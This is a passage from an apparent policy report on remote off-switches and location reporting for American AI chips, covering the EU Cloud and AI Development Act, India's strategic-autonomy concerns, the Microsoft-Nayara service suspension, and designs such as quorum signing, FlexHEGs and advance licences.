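American objections are mainly about market access. Industry associations from the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia have written to EU governments asking for changes "consistent with the principles of non-discrimination, proportionality, and openness", Propp reports, and American cloud companies have complained privately to the Commerce Department. Virkkunen told reporters that Europe was "not closing anyone out" (Daily Sabah's *EU unveils tech sovereignty package to advance own AI, cloud capacity*), but she also conceded that American technology giants would find it extremely difficult to meet the highest levels (TechRepublic's *EU Unveils 'Sovereignty Package' to Break Reliance on US, Chinese Tech*). Both statements can be true because about 70% of contracts would need only level 1.

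Propp, who advises companies on transatlantic technology policy, adds that Europe has some of the powers it dislikes the United States having. France, Spain and several other EU countries can demand evidence stored abroad, and EU sanctions have led an American cloud company to suspend service to a customer outside the EU. European ownership is not complete protection either. The law firm CMS cites a Canadian court that ordered the local subsidiary of a French cloud provider to hand over data stored outside Canada, which shows that a European company with business abroad can come under foreign pressure. These are fair points about hypocrisy, but they do little to address the concern of a ministry that wants its computers to keep running.

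ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, raises a more practical objection. It accepts that reducing dependence is a legitimate aim, but argues that the top levels risk "confusing sovereignty with insulation from the outside world", and that such insulation is not realistically available for the most important cloud and AI services. Insulation is clearly unavailable for chips, because Europe cannot replace Nvidia soon, but sovereignty in the sense used here does not require replacing Nvidia.

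European critics think the proposal is too weak. In Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion conclude that it is more likely to preserve the status quo than to reduce reliance on a few foreign providers. They note that level 2 would allow "sovereign cloud" arrangements with American companies, and that the Commission could recognize an associated country after the Act had passed. They also criticize the proposal for excluding hardware, because dependence on hardware is closely connected to dependence on software.

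Warso and Irion recommend that the assessment include critical hardware and its supply chains. Lawmakers could do this by requiring that chips not need permission from outside the EU to keep working. As far as anyone knows, the ordinary chips in European data centres already meet that requirement, so it would cost European clouds little now. It would be much easier to meet than a rule that chips must be European, which would be almost impossible for advanced AI. It would also show Nvidia and the US government that a chip with an off-switch could not be used for sensitive public work in Europe.

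The warning would matter more if it covered more buyers. Levels 3 and 4 account for about a tenth of public contracts, and Resilience Media doubts that protecting so few would solve the kill-switch problem. Extending the rule to level 2 would roughly triple that share but would still leave out private customers, who buy most of the world's AI chips. A chip company might also rather lose the European public sector's business than disobey an American law.

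### Where the Act stands

The Act is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must agree on it as equals (European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*). Members of the Parliament presented a report on it on November 11, 2026 (Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026)). A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress. The paper reports that several European groups support the Act, while the groups that complain of discrimination are mostly non-European.

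If the Act came into force at the end of 2027, governments would have until the end of 2028 to finish their first risk assessments, and then up to a year, until about the end of 2029, to move sensitive work to a suitable cloud. By the estimates given earlier, the first chips with secure hardware off-switches could become possible at about the same time, while public authorities were signing contracts with newly certified European clouds.

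The Parliament and the Council can still add hardware to the criteria before they pass the Act. After that, the Commission would have to review the criteria at least every 18 months and could amend them without proposing a new law. If American companies began to sell chips with off-switches, the Commission could quickly add a rule on them, but some European clouds might already have bought the chips. Until there is such a rule, a European cloud operator that wants chips without a switch will have to require them in its contract with the supplier.

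## India between American chips and strategic autonomy

Most EU countries are military allies of the United States, but no treaty commits another country to defend India. India follows a policy called strategic autonomy, which means working with several powers without depending on any of them, so that it can decide each question by its own interests. It buys transport aircraft from the United States, for example, and air-defence missiles from Russia.

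This makes a chip with an off-switch harder to sell to India than to Japan or Germany, which rely on American troops for their defence and so already have to trust Washington in a crisis. India expects to be at odds with Washington from time to time. In August 2025 the Trump administration added a 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil.

India also remembers the United States ending supplies for equipment already in use. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for the Tarapur nuclear power station, north of Mumbai, for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress tightened the export law in 1978, and American deliveries then stopped. France took over supplying the fuel in 1982.

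### The IndiaAI chip pool

The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that began in 2024, subsidizes computing for Indian startups and researchers. Private companies buy the chips and rent them out through the programme. Business Today (2026) reported a pool of more than 38,000 chips in June. By October the government was seeking 10,000 more, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

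Nearly all of these chips are probably American designs. Business Standard lists Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google as suppliers. In the first round of bidding, companies agreed to supply 18,693 chips, of which 14,376, or 77%, were Nvidia's H100s and H200s. The rest included AMD chips.

The companies that supply the chips are mostly Indian, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, so the US government could not order them to cut off a customer. The pool is therefore sovereign in the sense used here, even though its chips are American, but it would no longer be if the chips had an off-switch.

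For now, though, losing the pool would do limited harm. By August the government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The whole pool could deliver that much in about ten days. A senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake" in India, so the government would let suppliers sell computing abroad at commercial rates. A shutdown this year would hurt startups and researchers most, but the harm will grow if Indian ministries and banks start to run their services on these chips.

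### India under the American chip rules

The Biden administration's January 2025 rule put India in the middle of its three tiers. *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000 advanced GPUs?* (2025), by the Bengaluru think tank Takshashila Institution, explains that India could import computing power equal to 50,000 H100s until 2027, or 100,000 if its government reached an agreement with Washington. Companies granted trusted status could import more. Hsiao of DIGITIMES Asia puts their limit at the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years. These companies would have to meet American cybersecurity standards, secure their buildings to Pentagon standards and keep their supply chains independent of China.

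Takshashila argued in *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025) that the limits were far above India's demand at the time. But an American chip executive told the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that India would soon exceed the basic limit, which was only about 17,000 next-generation chips. The executive now looks closer to the truth, because NVIDIA says that Yotta's cloud alone uses over 20,000 of its Blackwell Ultra chips. Yotta might therefore have needed the trusted status.

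The conditions bothered Indian analysts as much as the numbers did. *Computational Resource Control*, from MP-IDSA, an institute funded by India's defence ministry, notes that middle-tier countries would have to align with American export policy to get more computing power. A government committed to strategic autonomy would not want to adjust its trade policy in exchange for chips.

The Trump administration dropped the rule before it took full effect, and BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026. India is not among the five countries that face new licence requirements because of the risk of diversion.

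The November rule could still affect Indian clouds that sell computing abroad. According to Morrison Foerster, its licence requirement for data centres that serve companies based in China starts at the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already above that level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Probably few Indian clouds have Chinese customers on that scale, but the rule lets Washington use the supply of new chips to influence how Indian companies use the chips they already have.

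### What the agreements with Washington promise

In February 2025 the American and Indian governments launched a technology partnership called TRUST, partly to help American companies build AI infrastructure in India. A year later, in a joint statement on trade, they referred to "significantly increasing trade in technology products, including GPUs", the type of chip that Nvidia makes. Business Today (2026) pointed out that the statement changed nothing immediately, because India faced no restrictions on advanced AI chips at the time.

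The statement was only a framework for a trade agreement, and changes in American tariffs have since brought the two sides back to talks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India-US Trade Pact and Tariffs* (2026). Separately, an American team planned to discuss AI and data security with Indian officials in November, according to Business Standard's *AI, data safety, intellectual property issues on US trade team agenda* (2026). The United States has therefore said it intends to sell India more chips, but it has given no known guarantee of supply.

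India has also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain alliance, and signed its San Francisco Declaration with the United States and eight other countries on November 15, 2026. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories promised to protect critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence or control" and to reduce excessive dependencies. The drafters presumably had China in mind, but an Indian negotiator could cite the same words to object to an American off-switch. None of the published accounts of these agreements mentions location reporting or remote disablement.

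### How Microsoft cut off an Indian refiner

India's best-known experience of a vendor stopping a service began when the EU placed sanctions on Nayara Energy, a Microsoft customer, on July 18, 2025. Nayara owns about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global. The EU sanctioned it mainly because Rosneft, the Russian oil company, holds 49.13% of it. Nayara's refinery is in India, where EU law does not apply, and Microsoft, the vendor, is American.

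By July 28 Microsoft had nevertheless suspended Nayara's services, including its email. Nayara complained that it could not reach its own data, although it had "fully paid-up licences" for the software (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). It sued Microsoft for breach of contract, and the Delhi High Court formally notified Microsoft of the case. Microsoft restored all the services at 10 a.m. on July 30, before the hearing (Rediff, 2025).

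The judges recorded only that the immediate problem was over and that Nayara could return to court if it recurred. They did not decide whether Microsoft may apply European sanctions to a customer in India. Nayara nonetheless announced that the court had closed the case in its favour.

The practical damage from the suspension is hard to separate from the other effects of the sanctions. The refinery cut its output that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

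Microsoft later told the Indian government that an old automated compliance system had enforced EU sanctions worldwide by default, according to StartupTalky's *Indian Government Considers Sovereign Cloud Mandate for Critical Sectors*. The system had "presumed" a legal connection with Europe because Microsoft's business was global. If that is true, perhaps nobody at Microsoft decided to cut off a large Indian refiner. A server that issues chip licences would probably also check owners against sanctions lists automatically, and could make the same mistake.

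In October 2025 Microsoft promised its Indian customers that it would tell them about any foreign government order to suspend their service, and would use legal remedies to keep the service running (Rediff's *Microsoft Updates Compliance After Nayara Fiasco*). These promises would help with a mistake or a doubtful order, but Microsoft would still have to obey a valid order from Washington. The promises also bind only Microsoft. Dataquest reports that SAP, a German software company subject to EU law, later also suspended its services to Nayara, and that Nayara went back to court.

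Indian officials seem to have concluded that a paid-up contract is not enough protection. StartupTalky reports that the government considered requiring critical sectors to use sovereign clouds. Hunny Bakshi, a retired army colonel, raised the military risk, asking Indians to imagine the same thing happening in "a hot war situation" (Business Today, 2025).

The case also shows that how much an Indian court could help would depend on who issued the chip licences. Microsoft has offices, staff and customers in India, so a judge in Delhi can put pressure on it. The court could do the same to Nvidia if Nvidia issued the licences, though an American order might prevent the company from complying. If the US Commerce Department issued them, the court would have almost no way to make it sign one.

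### Indian views on tracking and shutdown

The Indian government does not appear to have said publicly whether it would accept chips that report their location or chips with an off-switch. The known objections come from commentators. In an article about the Chip Security Act, the Indian magazine Swarajya wrote that relying on chips a foreign power could disable or monitor "sits uneasily" with India's push for data sovereignty. American trade groups have given a similar warning about foreign trust. Swarajya barely distinguishes monitoring from disabling, so even a chip that only reports its location might meet political resistance in India.

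An opinion piece in Rising Kashmir warns that a vendor's home government could compel the vendor to remotely disable hardware in India, and calls computing under foreign jurisdiction "leased". The writer mainly criticizes G42, an Abu Dhabi company, for its role in running a powerful AI cluster in India. The UAE could put pressure on such a cluster through its operator, and the United States could do so through the supply of chips.

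People in the industry sound much less worried about disclosure. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had made a list of approved customers in parts of Asia and was checking buyers more closely. The analysts interviewed for *New rules of AI chip access* (Singal, 2026) expected Indian companies, especially small ones, to face more paperwork and slower deliveries. They thought IndiaAI suppliers could fairly easily show who owned their chips and where the chips were, and none of them treated disclosure as a question of sovereignty.

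Location reporting is coming to India anyway, because Nvidia's November 30 requirement for foreign cloud companies would cover most of the IndiaAI suppliers. It is too early to know whether New Delhi will object.

### The plan for an Indian chip

India's long-term plan for avoiding foreign control is to design its own AI chip. In 2025 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, spoke of having an Indian GPU by 2029. He has also discussed making GPUs in India with Nvidia, according to Zee Business' *India plans sovereign GPUs as Ashwini Vaishnaw discusses local AI hardware manufacturing*. As with a European factory, making Nvidia's designs locally would not remove a switch built into them.

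Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam, an Indian company that trains AI models, is more cautious about the timing. "We are not in that race today," he told Business Today (2026) in June. He said India would have to import chips, though this might change in about five years. That would be around 2031, when Commerce could still be adding stronger requirements under the Chip Security Act.

An Indian chip would also need customers. Another opinion piece in Rising Kashmir argues that the government is undermining its own plan, because Indian engineers with cheap access to Nvidia's chips learn to use CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which leaves little demand for anything else. Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) recommends paying for open-source software that works on any company's chips. Such software would make it easier to switch to AMD or to an Indian design,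 and it could be ready sooner than the Indian chip.

India's record with home-grown replacements is mixed at best. Tech Policy Press cites Koo, an Indian alternative to Twitter that parts of the government promoted and that closed in 2024.

Even if India designed a successful AI chip, Washington would keep some leverage. India has no factory that can make advanced AI chips, so the first ones would probably come from Taiwan. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule kept the worldwide reach of American controls on advanced chips made abroad with American technology. It also narrowed the ways factories can show that an unapproved designer's chip is not a controlled AI chip. An Indian chip without an off-switch could therefore still need American permission to leave the factory.

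### What India would probably need

India has no official position, so the best guide to its terms may be the nuclear agreement it negotiated with the United States between 2005 and 2008. India accepted international inspections at 14 of its 22 reactors and exempted the other eight, which it could use for military purposes. Because of its experience with Tarapur, India also wanted protection against interruptions in fuel supply, and the United States agreed to help it build a reserve to cover the inspected reactors for as long as they ran.

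Judging by that pattern, India could probably accept location reporting in commercial data centres if military and other sensitive sites were exempt. It would want the checks to be no more precise than necessary, and would probably prefer Indian auditors to streaming data to America. The June text of the Chip Security Act would allow such an arrangement if Commerce agreed. India would also expect something in return, such as a written promise that it won't face new licence requirements, and terms at least as good as those of the UAE.

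India would find an off-switch much harder to accept. The equivalent of the fuel reserve would be either enough chip licences stored in India to last the life of the chips, or a signing key under Indian control. Either would protect India from another Tarapur, but Washington could then no longer disable the chips. A reserve of six months or a year might be a compromise for commercial clouds. For the armed forces and essential public services, India would more likely buy chips without an off-switch while it still can, although those will be outdated within a few years.

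## Shared keys and legal promises as limits on a unilateral shutdown

If the US government holds the signing key for India's chips, India depends on Washington, but giving India the key would leave Washington unable to disable them. Several proposals fall between these two options. Some would share the power to sign chip licences among several governments, so that no single government could disable a buyer's chips. Others would leave the key with the US government and use treaties, contracts or laws to limit when it may refuse to sign.

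### How many refusals it takes to stop a chip

In quorum signing, n parties each hold a secret key, and a chip accepts a licence only if at least k of them have signed it. A party that wants the chips to stop refuses to sign. The chips keep running as long as k parties keep signing, so a shutdown needs n − k + 1 refusals.

Suppose that the United States, India and France each hold one key for 50,000 chips in India:

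| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chips | Can Washington stop them alone? | Can India keep them running alone? | Keys a thief must steal to license smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of three | One | Yes | No | Three |
| Two of three | Two | No | No | Two |
| One of three | Three | No | Yes | One |

Three-of-three signing would leave India worse off than a switch controlled only by the United States, because France could also stop the chips. A third state may have its own quarrels with the buyer. The EU's sanctions on Nayara, for example, did not arise from any dispute between India and the United States.

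Under two-of-three signing, India and France could keep the chips running if Washington refused to sign. But France also buys American chips, and Washington could threaten to delay France's next shipment unless France refused too. India would therefore want a third signatory that could withstand American pressure, while Washington would want one that took smuggling seriously.

The same arithmetic applies to accidents, because a lost key or a broken server has the same effect on a chip as a refusal to sign. If each country's signing service were unavailable 1% of the time, and the failures were independent, three-of-three signing would fail about 3% of the time and two-of-three about 0.03%. Two-of-three signing would also still work if one key were permanently lost.

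Larger groups of key holders can make both abuse and theft harder. If ten states each held a key and seven had to sign, four would have to refuse to stop the chips, and thieves would need seven keys to license smuggled chips, though India would still have only one vote in ten.

### Why a buyer that can approve itself can't be stopped

If India's signature alone is enough to license a chip, India can license any chip it likes, including one it has secretly passed to a Chinese company, and the switch can't enforce export controls against India. If other signatures are also needed, some combination of other governments can shut down the chips in India's hospitals and ministries by refusing to sign. Better cryptography can't remove this dilemma, and neither can changing the number of signatures required. The rules can still change how many governments would have to agree to a shutdown, and which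 ones.

One compromise would let any one of several states other than the buyer sign. If the United States, France, Japan, Brazil and South Korea each held a key, India's chips would stop working only if all five refused. A joint refusal seems unlikely in a trade dispute, but quite possible if India were caught supplying chips to a hostile army. The drawback for Washington is that a smuggler would have to deceive or bribe only one of the five.

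### What the FlexHEG proposals say about joint control

The most developed work on joint control concerns flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small "guarantee processor" that handles everything going in or out. This processor could certify what the chip has been used for, or block uses that break agreed rules. Its design would be open source so that rival states could check it for hidden functions. The processor could also require a chip licence signed by any one, a majority or all of a set of governments.

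A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes how states might manage the rules together. All the "approvers", probably a few major states or blocs, would have to sign any change to the rules. Each version would expire after, for example, three months. If the approvers couldn't agree on a new version, a majority could extend the old one, so no single state could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

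The report acknowledges that this protection is weak in a small group. With three approvers, two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Letting any one approver extend the old rules would prevent this, but a state could then agree to stricter rules in public while secretly keeping the old ones in its own data centres. One possible remedy is to store each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that the state couldn't sign two conflicting versions.

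Joint control also has to cover changes to the group itself. An earlier design in *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) would let an update change who may vote and how many votes an update needs. With a two-of-three rule, the United States and France could vote India out. Petrie's security blocks would avoid this because nobody can change the keys built into them, but India could not then replace a signatory that turned hostile. If the chip company alone signed the firmware, it could remove the quorum rule altogether.

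Another idea is to give chips a fallback mode that nobody can remove. If a chip's licence or rules expired, it could still work in a small group with other chips. If the limit were 500 chips, a country with 50,000 could run 100 separate groups. That might be enough to keep public services going, though not to train a very large model. The fallback would suit a switch meant to stop dangerous training, but it would also let smuggled chips keep working in small groups. The researchers think it would be very hard to build into early versions, partly because loopholes couldn't be reliably fixed later.

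Petrie and colleagues also suggest sharing control of region locks. A chip could accept location checks from several countries' servers, so that no one state could disable it by recording false delays. The chip could also hide its identity from the server, which would make it harder to single out one buyer.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* makes the boldest suggestion, which is to give each bloc the power to disable much of the others' AI computing. If the United States shut down chips in Frankfurt, a European government could then shut down chips in Texas. This would deter the US government better than any promise, but the US government has little reason to accept it. The Chip Security Act would not even require location checks on chips inside the United States.

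FlexHEGs are a poor fit for most friendly buyers because researchers designed them mainly for a treaty between major powers that had come to see AI as dangerous in the way nuclear weapons are. The companion report suggests that smaller states could share one approver's vote, in which case the UAE would depend on its bloc as well as on the other approvers. States that make advanced chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing chips without the mechanism, but the UAE and India lack this option because they have no advanced chip factories.

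### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also draws on the nuclear comparison, proposing a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Members would export large quantities of the best chips only to states that met the safety standards of a new International AI Agency. A state that lost access for failing the standards could regain it by meeting them.

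A friendly buyer would gain published standards and an international body to help judge whether it had met them, which would be much better than a private letter from the Commerce Department. But the agreement needs only a few chip-producing states to participate actively, and Belfield concedes that the UAE and Saudi Arabia could "chafe" if it limited their access.

Belfield would add controls to the chips in the third of four phases, after a registry and audits. One possible control is "remote enforcement", under which a chip would slow down or stop without a regularly signed certificate from "a counterparty", which Belfield doesn't identify. Another is "multiparty control", under which a large training run would start only after every party had approved it. Belfield compares this to "distributing a veto".

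A distributed veto lets more governments halt computing, so it protects the world from a reckless training run but doesn't protect a buyer from a shutdown. If the same rule covered ordinary use, any member could halt a hospital's computers. A buyer worried about shutdowns needs a rule that lets one willing signatory, or a small number of them, keep the chips running.

Nobody has yet built a working system from these ideas. Ansari found that researchers had proposed sharing the power to disable chips among several jurisdictions but had not designed the arrangement in detail. Multiparty approval of training runs has no prototype either. According to Ansari, the main unresolved questions are how to manage the keys, what happens when a signatory doesn't respond, who chooses the signatories, and how much delay the approvals would add. The question of unresponsive signatories matters most to a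 buyer, because a government could stop the chips without admitting it by failing to answer.

### A key held by the buyer's government

A simpler arrangement would give the only key to the government of the country where the chips are supposed to run. The companion FlexHEG report mentions this option as a way to limit the spread and misuse of AI. Suppose thieves take 2,000 chips from a warehouse in Chennai and sell them in Shenzhen. India could stop issuing licences for them, and the chips would stop working when their last licences expired.

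Unlike a lock controlled by the chips' owner, this would also work against a smuggler's front company, because the company would still need licences from New Delhi. India would also need audits or location reports to know that the chips had gone. It could run those itself and share the results with Washington.

The scheme fails if the government is dishonest or careless. The report describes a "missing chips problem", in which a state claims to have lost some chips but moves them to a hidden data centre. The state could keep licensing them with its own key. It could try to prove that it had issued no licences for the missing chips, but Petrie and colleagues note that this is harder than proving that a licence exists. A public log of every licence might help, if chips rejected any licence not listed in it.

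A national key also gives the buyer's government more power over its own citizens and companies. A European cloud operator might have to worry about a refusal from the Hungarian or Spanish government instead of one from the US government. Courts in the buyer's country could at least review such a refusal, and voters could punish the government for it.

Washington could reasonably accept a national key held by a government whose honesty it trusted. The main risks there are theft and private smuggling, and the key deals with both. But if Washington wants the switch because it doubts the government itself, a key held by that government is no use.

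### Treaties and contracts

If the United States kept the only key, it could still sign a treaty promising to withhold licences only in certain cases, such as proven diversion to China. India has good reason to be wary of such a promise because it lost its supply of American fuel for the Tarapur nuclear plant. Congress could also override the treaty by passing a later law, which American courts would apply instead.

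Treaties also usually let members leave. The NPT allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. A notice period may be the most useful part of a treaty for a buyer, because it could give the buyer time to find other computing power. But if the buyer's chips ran on three-day licences, it would have to trust Washington to keep signing new ones throughout that period.

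A treaty with many members would be more credible than one with India alone, since breaking it would alarm every other buyer. It could also set up a panel to decide whether chips had been diverted. The panel's decision might not restart the chips, but Washington would find it harder to present a political shutdown as a security measure.

A contract with the chip company can deal with other risks. It could bar the company from withholding licences over a commercial dispute, set a penalty for mistakes, and require a person to approve any refusal. Such terms might have spared Nayara the automated cut-off that Microsoft later explained. A buyer can trust these terms because the company wants repeat business and usually has assets that a local court can seize.

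Contract terms offer much less protection against an American order. Chavez argues that contracts, corporate structure and product design can reduce a buyer's exposure, but that no guarantee can put American-owned cloud or AI services beyond the US government's reach. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to obey the June order, so it could not have kept a promise to give customers 90 days' notice. A court might award a buyer damages for a broken promise, but the chips would stay disabled.

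### American rules on when to cut access

Only the US government can agree to limit its power to order a cut-off. In *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, Chavez (2026) says that Washington can't promise allies it will never cut off American AI, but could set clear rules for doing so and eventually put them into law.

There is little sign of such rules so far. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when or by what standard to use it. An article in War on the Rocks proposes that Congress pass a statute defining the power and creating a review agency, which would decide cases subject to review by the courts.

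That proposal concerns access to models, but a similar law could cover chip licences. It might allow a refusal to renew a licence only after a written finding that particular chips had been diverted, let the buyer reply, and require renewals to continue until a judge had ruled. It would have to give foreign buyers a right to sue, because export-control decisions are now largely exempt from the usual court review. It would also have to bind more than the Commerce Department, because sanctions rest on separate powers and can also cut off access to technology, as they did when the ICC's prosecutor lost his email account.

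A buyer could put some trust in such a law because American companies would want it too. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) argues that the June order showed foreign customers that American AI is "a revocable dependency", and that this helps Chinese developers, whose open-weight models Washington can't recall. American companies losing sales for this reason would lobby and sue to make the government follow its own rules.

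Congress could still repeal the law, but repeal would normally take months and happen in public. The greater danger is an emergency exception, which Congress would almost certainly include. A buyer would need to know who could declare an emergency and how soon the declaration would lapse, since chips on weekly licences could all stop before a court held its first hearing.

### Licences handed over in advance

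Washington's promise to keep signing licences is most credible when it signs them in advance. Suppose each licence lasts 12 months and India receives the next one when six months remain. If Washington then refused to renew, each chip would keep running for at least another six months. India would get its notice period even if Washington broke all its other promises. This requires chips that can retain unused licences through a power cut, as in Petrie's firmware design.

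The drawback for Washington is that a smuggled chip would also run for six to 18 months, depending on when it last received a licence. Petrie and colleagues give another reason for shorter licences: owners can ignore a new rule until their current licence expires. They use three months as an example. Since AI chips last for several years, Washington might accept a longer period for a buyer with a good record of preventing smuggling.

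A neutral body could also hold a reserve of signed licences. The International Atomic Energy Agency set a precedent in Kazakhstan, where it has kept a stock of reactor fuel since 2019 for member states that lose their normal supply and can't replace it on the market. The body holding the licences could release them if Washington stopped renewing licences without evidence that the chips had been diverted. Washington couldn't take these licences back, because a chip would accept them like any others. The body would in effect be a second authorizer, and the buyer would have to trust it to release the licences even if the United States objected.

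## How much leverage each design adds

An off-switch gives the US government new leverage only if it can do something that existing American powers can't. The government can already refuse to let a country buy more chips, stop American companies from supporting the ones it has, and order American cloud companies to drop a customer. None of these would stop chips that a foreign government owns and runs in its own building, but an off-switch could do so within a day.

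### The power to block and the power to watch

International networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining where everyone else already is. Banks all over the world, for example, rely on one messaging service, SWIFT, to arrange transfers. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes two kinds of power that a government can get from its authority over a hub. The "panopticon effect" lets the government learn from what passes through the hub, and the "chokepoint effect" lets it limit or penalize other countries' use of the hub.

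A government can have the power to collect information through a network without the power to cut other countries off from it, or the reverse. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and its allies had both powers over SWIFT. On the internet, the United States could make American companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off.

Refusing to sell chips is closer to an older kind of leverage, which Farrell and Newman treat separately, where a country needs a product and has no other supplier. Once an ordinary chip has arrived, its owner can use it without going through anyone in America. If the chip needed licences, the owner would have to keep renewing them with the authorizer, which would become a hub with a chokepoint. Location reporting also creates a hub, but only information passes through it, so the US government could monitor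 the chips (a panopticon) but couldn't use the hub to cut off access to them (a chokepoint).

Banks use SWIFT because it is efficient, so leaving would be expensive even if nobody stopped them. A licensing service, by contrast, would give data centre owners nothing they want, so they would have a strong reason to look for chips that work without a licence. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications network behind international trade, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

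Monitoring chips can also make other kinds of pressure more effective. Farrell and Newman quote the historian Harold James, who writes that British planners could see where strategic goods went and how to interrupt them because Britain was central to trade, finance and insurance. Location reports could let BIS refuse sales to one company whose chips had moved while still allowing sales to its neighbours. They could also reveal what Chavez calls "drift", in which a data centre with 100,000 licensed chips grows through small additions until it is much bigger than anything American officials reviewed. But a register good enough to catch smugglers might also show Washington which buyers it could hurt most.

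The chips' reports would have gaps, and a chip that stops reporting may just be off. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once.

### Comparing the levers

| Lever | Time until it hurts the buyer | Installed chips | Smallest target | Recovery if Washington relents | Main cost to the United States |
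|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing export licences | Months or years | Keep running | One buyer | Months, while new chips arrive | Lost chip sales |
| Stopping updates and support | Months | Keep running, with more security and repair problems | One customer | Days or weeks | Lost support fees and goodwill |
| Suspending a cloud service | Minutes or hours | Stop working for the customer, who is only renting them | One account | Hours, if the data is intact | Lost cloud customers |
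| Location reporting | No direct harm | Keep running | None, but it helps officials choose targets | Nothing to restore | A few million dollars a year and some distrust |
| Off-switch | A day to a year, depending on the chip licence | Stop or slow down | One chip | Hours | Lost sales to many buyers |

Washington can decide to refuse sales very quickly, though the harm to a buyer builds up much more slowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made its latest rule public on Monday, November 16, 2026, and it took effect that Thursday. By issuing it as an "interim final rule", Commerce avoided much of the usual process, including advance notice and comment, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), also lets the commerce secretary add countries to the list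 of five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

American law also covers some chips that have already been delivered. Under the November rule, if a data centre in Abu Dhabi buys its chips lawfully and later starts renting a large amount of computing to a Chinese company, the owner or operator would need an export licence for that change of use. Morrison Foerster says this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original purchase.

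In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance on data centres that may have received advanced chips without the required export licence. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports of advanced computing items*, the guidance does not require them to stop using or servicing the chips "until further notice". This leniency applies to "bona fide operators" who otherwise follow the rules (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). BIS could presumably withdraw it and tell them to stop.

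Such an order could not physically stop a chip. A multinational cloud company would probably obey, because it needs American suppliers and customers, but a defence ministry with its own engineers could ignore it. The November rule is also meant to put pressure on governments, since countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing under American export rules. With an off-switch, Washington could enforce an order without the ministry's cooperation.

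An off-switch could also be more selective than a sales ban. The authorizer could refuse licences to a single building, or perhaps limit a single kind of work. O'Gara and colleagues list several things a chip could meter besides time, including the amount of data it exchanges with other chips. A licence that limited only this exchange might prevent a country from training a large model while still letting each chip run smaller models by itself. Washington could then put pressure on a government without shutting down its hospitals. American officials would find such a mild measure easier to approve, so they might use it more often.

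Washington might also find a switch tempting because it could reverse a shutdown quickly. If it lifted a sales ban after a year, the buyer would have to wait for new chips to arrive and for engineers to install them. Chips that had stopped for lack of a licence could be working again within hours of receiving one. Because a shutdown is easy to reverse, it is also easier to carry out, which makes the threat more believable. The buyer's trust would take much longer to recover, as the reaction to the brief withdrawal of Anthropic's models suggests.

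The direct cost of these controls is small compared with the value of the chips. CSIS estimates that location checks would need 100 to 500 servers, costing $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and a firmware update costing under $1 million. That is far more than IAPS estimated, but still very little for a company of Nvidia's size. Changing the hardware would be harder. CSIS says that major design changes typically take two to three years, and that designing a leading AI chip already costs more than $500 million. The biggest cost of an off-switch would probably be lost sales for American companies.

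### A buyer with 35,000 chips

Suppose a Gulf company owns 35,000 American chips, the number that Washington approved for each of the two Gulf buyers in November 2025, and retires a fifth of them, or 7,000, every year. The retirement rate is only an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and it implies that each chip lasts five years. If the company fell out with Washington, it would have this much computing left:

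| What Washington does | After two days | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses new export licences | Almost 35,000 chips | 28,000 (80%) | 21,000 (60%) |
| Refuses them with the help of location reports | Almost 35,000 chips | 28,000 (80%) | 21,000 (60%) |
| Stops renewing daily chip licences | None | None | None |
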